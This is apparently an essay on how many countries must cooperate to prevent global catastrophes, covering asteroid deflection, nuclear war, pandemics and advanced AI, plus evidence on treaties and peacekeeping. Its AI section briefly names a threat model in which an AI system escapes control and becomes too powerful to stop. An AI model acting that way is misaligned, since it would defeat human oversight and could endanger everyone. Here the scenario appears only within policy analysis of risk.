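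They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people, and put the chance of such an impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. They then considered how somebody could cause one. Nuclear explosions near an asteroid called 1991 OA, with a total yield of about 60 megatons, could direct it at the Earth in 2070. Only about 100 asteroids of roughly that size were known, so a suitable one would appear about once a century. If astronomers catalogued all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might find one within a few years.

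Sagan and Ostro supported the catalogue but wanted governments to wait before building the means of deflection. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so governments would lose almost nothing by waiting. They made an exception for comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning, but thought a defence against those would be unaffordable and even more dangerous.

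Governments have already tested a way to deflect asteroids. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. The European Space Agency's Hera probe arrived in November 2026 to inspect the result and found a crater the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). The test showed that a spacecraft can be steered into an asteroid, but DART was far too small to move one that could end civilisation.

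An asteroid would be a poor weapon for most purposes. The attacker would have to wait years for the impact, other countries could watch the asteroid's orbit change, and the attacker would suffer too. Nuclear powers already have faster and more precise missiles for threatening an enemy. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about a ruler who didn't care about survival, and pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. The risk of a natural impact is so small that even a very unlikely misuse could outweigh it. According to Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any fifty-year period at about 1 in 10,000 and thought misuse was almost certainly more likely.

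One capable country is enough to protect against natural asteroids, but preventing the use of asteroids as weapons requires restraint from every country with the technology to redirect them. Very few countries have it today, though more could acquire it.

### Nuclear war

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) lists nuclear war among the dangers that require most or all countries to cooperate. This seems too broad if the concern is extinction. The report notes that the United States and Russia have more than 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and that in 2017 only they could fight a war with about 4,000 of them. In one model, such a war would cool the Earth by around 8°C and prevent people from growing food for four or five years. An agreement between two countries, or three as China's arsenal grows, could remove most of that danger.

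A smaller nuclear war could still be a global catastrophe. Some models suggest that one involving 100 weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation, though the Global Priorities Project thinks this may be too pessimistic. Most of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have enough for such a war, so nearly all nine would have to show restraint to prevent it. Other countries would also have to remain without nuclear weapons, which is why the NPT needs so many members. The number of countries that must cooperate therefore depends on which catastrophe they want to prevent.

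### Pandemics and engineered pathogens

A pandemic combines all three kinds of problem. Detecting an outbreak is close to a weakest-link problem, because a new disease can spread from any country that misses it or hides it. China concealed the SARS outbreak at first, and international rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem. American researchers used private American money to develop both of the main polio vaccines, which people now use around the world. Making enough doses is mostly a summation problem, because a dose from one factory can replace a missing dose from another.

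A worldwide health agency is therefore most useful when it watches for outbreaks and helps countries that can't do this themselves. It is less important for developing vaccines, at least against diseases that also threaten rich countries. Barrett points out that no rich country gains enough to develop vaccines for diseases that affect only the poor, so those vaccines need shared funding or aid.

Engineered pathogens are closer to a pure weakest-link problem. The Global Priorities Project thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to cause extinction, but that people may learn to design diseases that are both much deadlier and more infectious. Writers at Vision of Earth argue that every country would have to forbid some kinds of research, because one country that allowed them could endanger everybody. Their argument holds if scientists in every country have the skills and equipment to do the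 research. While only some countries have them, those countries' laws matter far more than other countries' laws.

Even universal membership would not be enough, because the weakest link may be a laboratory or a single scientist that a government misses despite sincerely enforcing a ban. Barrett, who also classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, expects governments to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. This makes sense for each country, since its own precautions can't stop an attack that starts abroad. But if governments developed defences that worked against almost any pathogen, one careless country would be much less dangerous to the rest.

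### Advanced AI

Vision of Earth also suggests that AI may become a weakest-link problem. If one uncontrollable superintelligent system could destroy humanity, it wouldn't matter how careful the other developers had been.

At present, however, very few countries could build such a system. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's AI supercomputing power. Most of the other 191 UN members don't have the chips for the largest training runs, so they could ignore a ban on them without making anyone less safe. The weakest link is probably a company, since several American and Chinese developers compete at or near the frontier and any one of them could be reckless. But the US and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all of these developers.

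Open-weight models make this less reassuring. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable chips can run and alter the model, and the developer can't take the weights back. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in one American company's model could therefore be available in almost every country within a year or so.

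How much open copies of AI models matter depends on the danger. If the main threat is a system that escapes control and quickly becomes too powerful to stop, the outcome depends on the first developer to build one, and open copies released some months later would make little difference. They matter more if the main threat is people using AI to design pathogens or attack computer networks, because a model several months old may be good enough and an enormous number of people could cause harm.

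Somebody has to train and publish a model before others can download it. The United States and China could forbid their developers to publish models above a certain level of ability. This would confine the problem to a few countries until developers elsewhere could train such models.

An agreement between two countries may not be enough for very long. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, an AI training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips became no cheaper. Dozens of governments and many private groups could afford that. Controls on chips and research might slow the spread, but the agreement would gradually cover less of the danger.

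AI safety is also partly a best-shot problem, because only one research team would need to find a reliable method of keeping advanced AI under control, and others could copy it. But every developer of dangerous systems would have to use the method, including those who thought it too slow or expensive.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it is too dangerous to build. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that cooperation changes fundamentally when countries know for certain where a catastrophic threshold lies, because each then has a clear reason to help the others stay short of it. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *All It Takes Is One*, found in an experiment that uncertainty about how much effort was needed was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution.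 Non-binding promises improved the chances of success. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) found that people in weakest-link experiments would set up institutions and contribute more as a result, though still less than was best for the group.

These results give some support to non-binding declarations on AI, which critics often dismiss as useless. But participants in such experiments all benefit if the group succeeds, whereas a government that expects to win an AI race may not see an agreed limit as a success.

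### How a danger changes class

The number of countries that have to act can change as technology spreads. Until the 1970s, every country had to eliminate smallpox. After eradication, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially kept the virus, so the known danger depended mainly on two governments. Then in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had made horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Any country with a well-equipped laboratory may now be able to recreate smallpox, and the companies that sell DNA are now part of the defence against it.

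Governments can sometimes reduce the need for every country to act. If all the companies that make DNA checked their orders for dangerous sequences, a scientist in a country with weak laws would find it harder to obtain them. Cheaper machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would weaken that protection.

AI seems likely to go from a danger that only a few countries could create to one that many could, as smallpox did after eradication. The United States and China could make an agreement now without waiting for 191 other governments, but it would need to include a way to bring in new countries before they could build dangerous systems. Those countries would be more likely to join if they had helped write the rules.

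## How existential risk ranks against war and automation

Vision of Earth ranks existential risk above war and automation but gives little explanation. Philosophers have argued for putting existential risk first more fully, citing the number of lives at stake, the lack of a second chance and neglect by governments.

### Why extinction might come first

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over centuries, and there might be new generations for billions of years. If everyone died, those descendants would never be born.

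Many people deny that it would be a great loss if future people never existed. In their view, extinction would be roughly as bad as eight billion deaths, not trillions of times worse than any other disaster.

On either view, it matters that extinction allows no second chance. Governments usually improve their institutions after something has gone wrong. They founded the United Nations after a world war and rewrote the rules on reporting diseases after SARS. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so people have to prevent it without having experienced it first.

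Governments also have little incentive to try, because they can free-ride on each other's efforts and future generations can't vote. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that humanity spent less than 0.001 per cent of its income, or under a billion dollars a year, on measures aimed at existential risk. Extra money often does more good where people have spent little, provided somebody knows how to use it.

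### Estimates of the danger

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the chance from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. The nuclear figure is low because survivors would probably recover. Shulman and Thornley note in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) that Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent. Ranking dangers by existential risk alone therefore places nuclear war far below AI, even though a nuclear war could kill billions.

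In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts on existential risk debated "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of argument hardly changed their minds. It is hard to know which group to trust, because the superforecasters' record was on questions that resolve within a few years, and many of the experts had chosen their field because the danger worried them.

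The institute surveyed another panel in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of the same size:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

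Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 per cent of the risk to AI. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

AI researchers disagree even more widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10 per cent. The models' answers probably reflect what people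 have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

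These estimates cannot be checked against past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. They are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but very poor evidence for any particular probability. It is more useful to ask how low the probability would have to be before extinction stopped looking like the larger problem.

### Extinction compared with deaths in war

If the chance of extinction over the next 75 years is 1 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, or about a million a year. This figure is the world's eight billion people multiplied by the 1 per cent probability that they all die. There would still be a 99 per cent chance of no deaths from extinction over that period.

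Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts deaths from organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600. That is about a quarter of the expected deaths from extinction, even though 2025 was the second deadliest year since 1994. At least 94,700 of those people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and about 76,500 died in one-sided attacks on civilians, many of them in Sudan.

The comparison slightly understates the relative importance of war. Many people alive today will die of other causes within 75 years, and allowing for this would reduce the million to perhaps 600,000 if the danger is spread evenly over the period. Uppsala's total also excludes deaths from hunger or disease caused by war. Without either adjustment, the two problems would rank equally if the chance of extinction were about 0.23 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is far below that can reasonably put war first, at least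 if only people now alive count.

What an institution should work on also depends on whether anyone can measure its progress, not only on the size of the problem. An institution that prevented a tenth of the deaths in organised violence would save about 24,000 people a year. To match that, an institution working against extinction would need to cut the risk only from 1 per cent to about 0.98 per cent. Nobody could measure such a small change, while people can usually tell whether a ceasefire has held.

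### The time of perils

If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. Ord expects the risk to fall within a few centuries if humanity lasts that long. Writers on the subject call the present era a "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan.

The argument from future lives depends heavily on that fall. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

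*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six, *V* is 5*v*, so humanity can expect about five centuries. If people removed all the risk from this century but left later centuries as dangerous as before, *V* would rise to 6*v*. The gain would be one century rather than millions of years, because another catastrophe would probably follow fairly soon.

More generally, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, however high the risk was. People who believe the danger is very high therefore can't simply assume that humanity would have a vast future if they saved it. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises this value, but even if their value grew with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth only 4.5 centuries like this one.

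Thorstad then supposes that the risk is 20 per cent per century now but falls later. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

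Reducing risk now has enormous value only if the danger soon becomes much smaller. Jebari and Adler reply that a world system of governance could bring this about, mainly by ending rivalry between the great powers, but they say it is difficult to predict how far the danger would fall. To reach even the middle row of the table, the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold and stay that low.

Existential risk would also have to stay low for a very long time. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded today might last several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would still exist in millions of years. An institution that did last that long would raise the strongest fears of entrenched power, because people would need it to be permanent but also need a way to correct it.

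Another reason to expect safety is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes on AI and economic growth, argued in 2020 that as people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology drives most of the danger, and that safety technology, such as asteroid deflection, can also be dangerous. He adds that free-riding will keep safety spending too low, but free-riding is also a reason to want international institutions, which could help countries share the cost.

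Thorstad argues convincingly against the claim that preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice, but the case for prevention is still strong. If the population stayed near eight billion, cutting a 20 per cent risk this century to 18 per cent would avert about 160 million deaths in expectation, even without counting later centuries.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They also think a democracy couldn't act fully on the argument from future lives. A government that did might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would rebuild civilisation after a disaster, and voters would vote it out.

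Combining Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war gives about a 17 per cent chance over a century, or 1.85 per cent per decade, of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. On those figures, the average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

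Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases and research on AI safety. These would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The calculation of the benefits has four steps:

1. They assume that the measures would cut the chance of a disaster over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
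3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

The assumption in the first step is the most doubtful. The measures would break even if they cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small part of a 1.85 per cent risk, but if Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the measures would have to remove a third of the risk to break even. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, though this is also a judgement.

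The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost.

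Most of this spending would not need a global institution. About $299 billion of the $320 billion itemised is for pandemic protection, much of it inside the United States. The body that supports the ban on biological weapons would get $80 million a year, well under 1 per cent of the total. International cooperation matters more for expensive projects. On these assumptions, for example, a $1 trillion project that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than it gained, but several countries could share the cost and all benefit.

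### Putting present harms first

Critics of the focus on extinction would start with harms people already suffer. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they argue that speculation about the future distracts society from discrimination, invasions of privacy and violations of labour rights by today's AI. Cremer and Kemp make a related objection to letting a small group define catastrophe for everyone.

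The best reason for this ranking is that people can see whether a remedy for a known harm is working. An agency meant to prevent extinction could fail for decades without anyone noticing, or take credit for averting a disaster that was never going to happen. But this doesn't make the danger smaller, so it is mainly a reason to design such an agency carefully and check its work in other ways.

The claim about distraction is less persuasive, because fear of extinction seems to have little influence on what voters want governments to do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Politicians who ignore discrimination or job losses probably have other reasons.

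Automation is difficult to compare with war or extinction because its main harm is lost work and income, not death. It may also be much more likely. Someone who thinks mass unemployment is close and extinction is very unlikely could sensibly give priority to jobs. But the two dangers are related, because the rapid progress that experts associate with a higher risk of catastrophe would also produce AI able to do nearly all human work. A government that expects machines to replace most workers soon therefore has reason to worry more about a catastrophe too.

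### Putting war first

A different ranking puts war first because it makes other dangers worse. Jebari and Adler use this reasoning in their case for political unity, since rival powers build dangerous technologies quickly and distrust each other's promises. War can also spread disease, as the First World War helped spread the 1918 influenza. Ord calls great-power war a "risk factor", meaning that it raises existential risk, though not necessarily as the direct cause. He guessed that it adds more than one percentage point to the risk this century, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war alone.

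If Ord is even roughly right, keeping peace between the great powers is one of the best ways to prevent extinction, so preventing war and preventing extinction largely coincide as priorities. A war between the United States and China, for example, would wreck cooperation on AI and pathogens. But the argument doesn't cover wars like the one in Sudan, which has killed enormous numbers of civilians though it probably has little effect on the chance of extinction. Ending that war is urgent for the sake of the people there, and an institution that judged wars only by their effect on human survival would neglect them.

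Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. They included those between Russia and Ukraine and between India and Pakistan, and three of these four states have nuclear weapons. This strengthens the case for working on war now, whatever one's reason for doing so.

### How the public and officials rank the dangers

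Most people put familiar dangers first. In the surveys of 33 countries and territories reported in GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public’s Most Urgent Global Threats* (2026), people consistently rated war, climate change and extreme poverty as both very serious and among the most urgent problems. War tended to rank highest in Europe, climate change often led in parts of Asia and the Pacific, and poverty was especially prominent in Africa, Latin America and North America.

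YouGov (2026) polled seven richer countries in June and July, and climate change was the biggest or joint-biggest perceived threat in five of them. Poles were especially worried about military attack, which 43 per cent named, and 39 per cent of Americans named political extremism.

The public and specialists also differ on the likely causes of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics far higher than the risk from nuclear war. The public may be thinking of the most likely way for a huge number of people to die, which is a reasonable worry even if some would survive.

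Leaders and experts rank the dangers differently depending on how far ahead they look. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents ranked armed conflict between states second among risks for 2026, fifth for 2028 and outside the top ten for 2036. They ranked harm from AI eighth for 2026, thirtieth for 2028 and fifth for 2036. Unemployment and lack of economic opportunity came thirteenth for 2028. The 2026 ranking is based on which single risk respondents thought was biggest, and only 4 per cent chose AI, so its apparent fall between 2026 and 2028 may mean little. But its rise between 2028 and 2036 suggests that many leaders expect AI to become a serious problem later.

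These rankings show what governments could easily win support for. They are weaker evidence of what matters most, because people tend to notice dangers they have already experienced, and human extinction has never happened. An institution with a mandate to prevent war would probably win public support more easily than one with a mandate to prevent extinction, even if both did much the same work.

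### When the ranking matters

The case for many institutions, including any that keep the great powers at peace, doesn't depend on which danger ranks first. For example, better detection of new diseases is worth paying for even if no future pandemic is worse than COVID-19.

The ranking matters more when an institution would have serious drawbacks, and the probability of extinction then matters more than its rank. Suppose a twenty-year halt to advanced AI delayed medical discoveries that would have saved a million lives a year, leading to 20 million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the halt would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent should oppose the halt, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should probably support it if it would work. The same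 disagreement affects how much surveillance and how much risk of lasting tyranny people would accept.

Governments also have to choose when one aim gets in the way of another. For example, they might want Russia to join a treaty on dangerous AI while sanctioning it over Ukraine. If Russia demanded an end to the sanctions in return for signing, those who prioritize preventing extinction might accept, and those who prioritize ending aggression would probably refuse.

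## What international institutions have achieved against war and dangerous technology

People who want stronger international institutions point to the recovering ozone layer and the small number of countries with nuclear weapons. Sceptics point to the wars in Ukraine and Sudan, and to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons. All these examples are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without the institutions.

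### Armed conflict since 1945

Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of them, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths during the year. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. Deaths in one-sided attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold in a year, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013.

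The number of conflicts exaggerates how much war has worsened since the 1940s, because the world now has more than three times as many people and far more states. The Korean War killed at least two million people in three years. But 2025 was a bad year compared with recent decades, and the UN hasn't ended armed conflict.

Defenders of the UN can reply that governments founded it to prevent a third world war, which hasn't happened. Waltz credited nuclear deterrence instead. The long peace is weak evidence for either view. Even if the chance of a world war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent.

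### What the veto prevents

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly made a similar demand within a week, by 141 votes to 5, but could not enforce it. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft calling for a ceasefire in Sudan that the other fourteen members supported.

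Diplomats often drop a resolution once a permanent member threatens to veto it. These resolutions don't appear in the voting record, so nobody knows how many the veto has stopped.

Abolishing the veto would not have solved all these problems, however. In June 2024 the Council did pass a resolution demanding that a Sudanese paramilitary force end its siege of El Fasher. The Council sent nobody to enforce it, and the paramilitaries captured the city sixteen months later. In Ukraine, a Council without a veto could have ordered sanctions, but using force would have meant a war with a nuclear power.

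The veto in the UN Security Council probably matters most when the offender is weak enough to stop but a permanent member protects it. No permanent member protected Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the Council authorised the war that drove Iraqi forces out.

### Peacekeepers in civil wars

The best evidence that the UN reduces violence comes from peacekeeping, in which governments lend it soldiers and police. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compares the number of peacekeepers in African conflicts each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians killed. The study covered 36 conflicts, 12 of which had UN missions, according to Shannon's guest post about the research, *Meg Shannon*.

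Hultman and her colleagues found that fewer civilians died where the UN had more peacekeeping troops and police. Several thousand troops and several hundred police were associated with what Shannon calls a "dramatic reduction" in killings. Earlier researchers had often judged peacekeeping by a single case, such as the failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda, or had treated all missions as alike, even though they ranged from a few unarmed observers to 30,000 armed personnel.

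The researchers later also studied deaths in battle. In an article for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, they report that civil wars without UN troops averaged almost 22 combat deaths a month, compared with about six where the UN had 10,000 troops. Troops reduced these deaths more than police did, probably because troops are more often on the front line, where they can keep the two sides apart.

Walter, Howard and Fortna reviewed many studies of peacekeeping in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020) and concluded that it is strongly related to peace, despite its well-known problems. Fortna had earlier found that peacekeepers cut the risk of a civil war restarting by more than half. The three researchers recommend that the field stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study which practices work, and where.

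The main weakness of this evidence is that the UN doesn't send peacekeepers to wars at random. A mission needs the Security Council's approval and usually the host government's consent. Peacekeepers will seem more effective than they are if they mostly go where the fighting is already dying down, and less effective if they mostly go to the worst wars.

In *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020) used the rotation of African countries on the Security Council to separate the effect of peacekeepers from the reasons for sending them. A country has more influence over where peacekeepers go while it is on the Council, and the timing of its turn should have little to do with how a particular war is going. They found that peacekeepers helped to protect civilians. The method assumes that a country on the Council doesn't also reduce the killing in some other way, for example by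 mediating.

The political scientist Matthew Kocher reanalysed the 2013 data and found "little evidence" that peacekeepers protected civilians, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, an article in a student journal. Hultman and her colleagues published a response. The later study, which used a different method, makes it more likely that the effect is real, but the exact size of the effect is still uncertain.

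Peacekeeping also has a political limit. Ratner, a writer for Inkstick Media, reports that peacekeepers reduce killings by rebels but not by governments, whose consent they need to stay. In 2023 the military government of Mali told the UN mission there to leave, and the mission left by the end of the year.

*PRIO's U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a simulation of much larger peacekeeping missions. They would have cost about $17 billion a year, roughly twice the budget at the time, and prevented about 150,000 battle deaths between 2001 and 2013. If the extra cost was $8.5 billion a year, each life saved would have cost about $740,000, roughly a tenth of the lowest value Shulman and Thornley use for a life.

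In the simulation, the six major conflicts of 2013 would have fallen to two or three. But the six included the wars in Syria and Pakistan, and neither government seems likely to have admitted a large UN force. In October 2025, UN officials said that a shortage of money would force them to cut peacekeeping forces by about a quarter.

Peacekeeping therefore seems to pass Vision of Earth's test of doing better than governments acting separately. But the evidence comes from civil wars in fairly weak states, so it does little to show whether an institution could restrain a great power.

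### Do treaties work in general?

The broadest study of treaties, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), collected 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. It found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, but treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian problems and the sea mostly didn't. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice examined that seemed able to make these other treaties more effective.

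This result is a reason to doubt that the AI declarations that governments signed in 2026 will work, since they had no enforcement. However, it is an average over very different agreements, and a few large successes can matter more than many failures. Yearly trade is also much easier to measure than a disaster that a treaty may have prevented.

The finding about enforcement also has a selection problem. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments often keep treaties because doing so requires little more than what they would have done anyway. Governments may likewise accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply. Adding penalties to a weapons treaty might then reduce its membership without improving any government's behaviour.

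Trade treaties are also unusually easy to enforce, because if one country breaks its promise to cut tariffs, another can raise its own in return. But if a country secretly makes biological weapons, its rival can't sensibly punish it by making some too.

The NPT may be an exception to the poor record of security treaties. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members. After trying to account for countries with no interest in the bomb being more likely to join, they found that membership made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

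### Four attempts to control a technology

Four treaties with nearly universal membership have had very different results:

| Treaty and year it took effect | Who joined | Who checks | Who cheated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1970) | 191 states, but never India, Israel or Pakistan | IAEA inspectors | Six states, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than people once feared |
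| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nearly 190 states | Nobody | The Soviet Union, on a very large scale | No government openly keeps biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Almost every state, but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea | Inspectors from a permanent agency | Syria, and according to Western governments Russia | Members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes |
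| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Every UN member | Governments report, and scientists measure the air | Factories in eastern China | Countries phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because American protection and pressure also kept allies such as South Korea from building their own.

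The IAEA's inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed its secret weapons programme, which became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then gave the agency wider powers.

Detecting violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not been enough to end them. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after negotiating with the United States and Britain. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, before inspectors had seen it. North Korea left the treaty and built bombs. Inspectors can provide evidence and sometimes an early warning, but the outcome has depended on what powerful states did next.

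**Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by developing weapons in a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

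The convention still has no system of verification. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey first published in 2019, report that the convention's support unit had three people. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The objection had some merit, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons.

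The agency that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million, according to Rhodes and Kemp. Its inspectors watched members destroy their stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last declared weapons in July 2023.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack it for killing civilians with nerve gas. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its chemical weapons capability, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN inquiry that had blamed Syria. In response, the convention's members voted in 2018 to let their own agency identify those responsible for chemical attacks, which they could do because no member had a veto.

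Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another country, but none has ever done so. They may fear retaliatory inspections or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. These chemicals include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. The protocol restricts trade in them with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Poorer countries got more time to comply and a fund to help pay for substitutes. If members can't reach consensus on tightening limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, a large enough majority can adopt limits that bind all members.

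In 2018 scientists reported that the banned chemical CFC-11 was entering the air faster than it should have been. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The scientists did not need permission to enter factories, because instruments in other countries could detect the gas.

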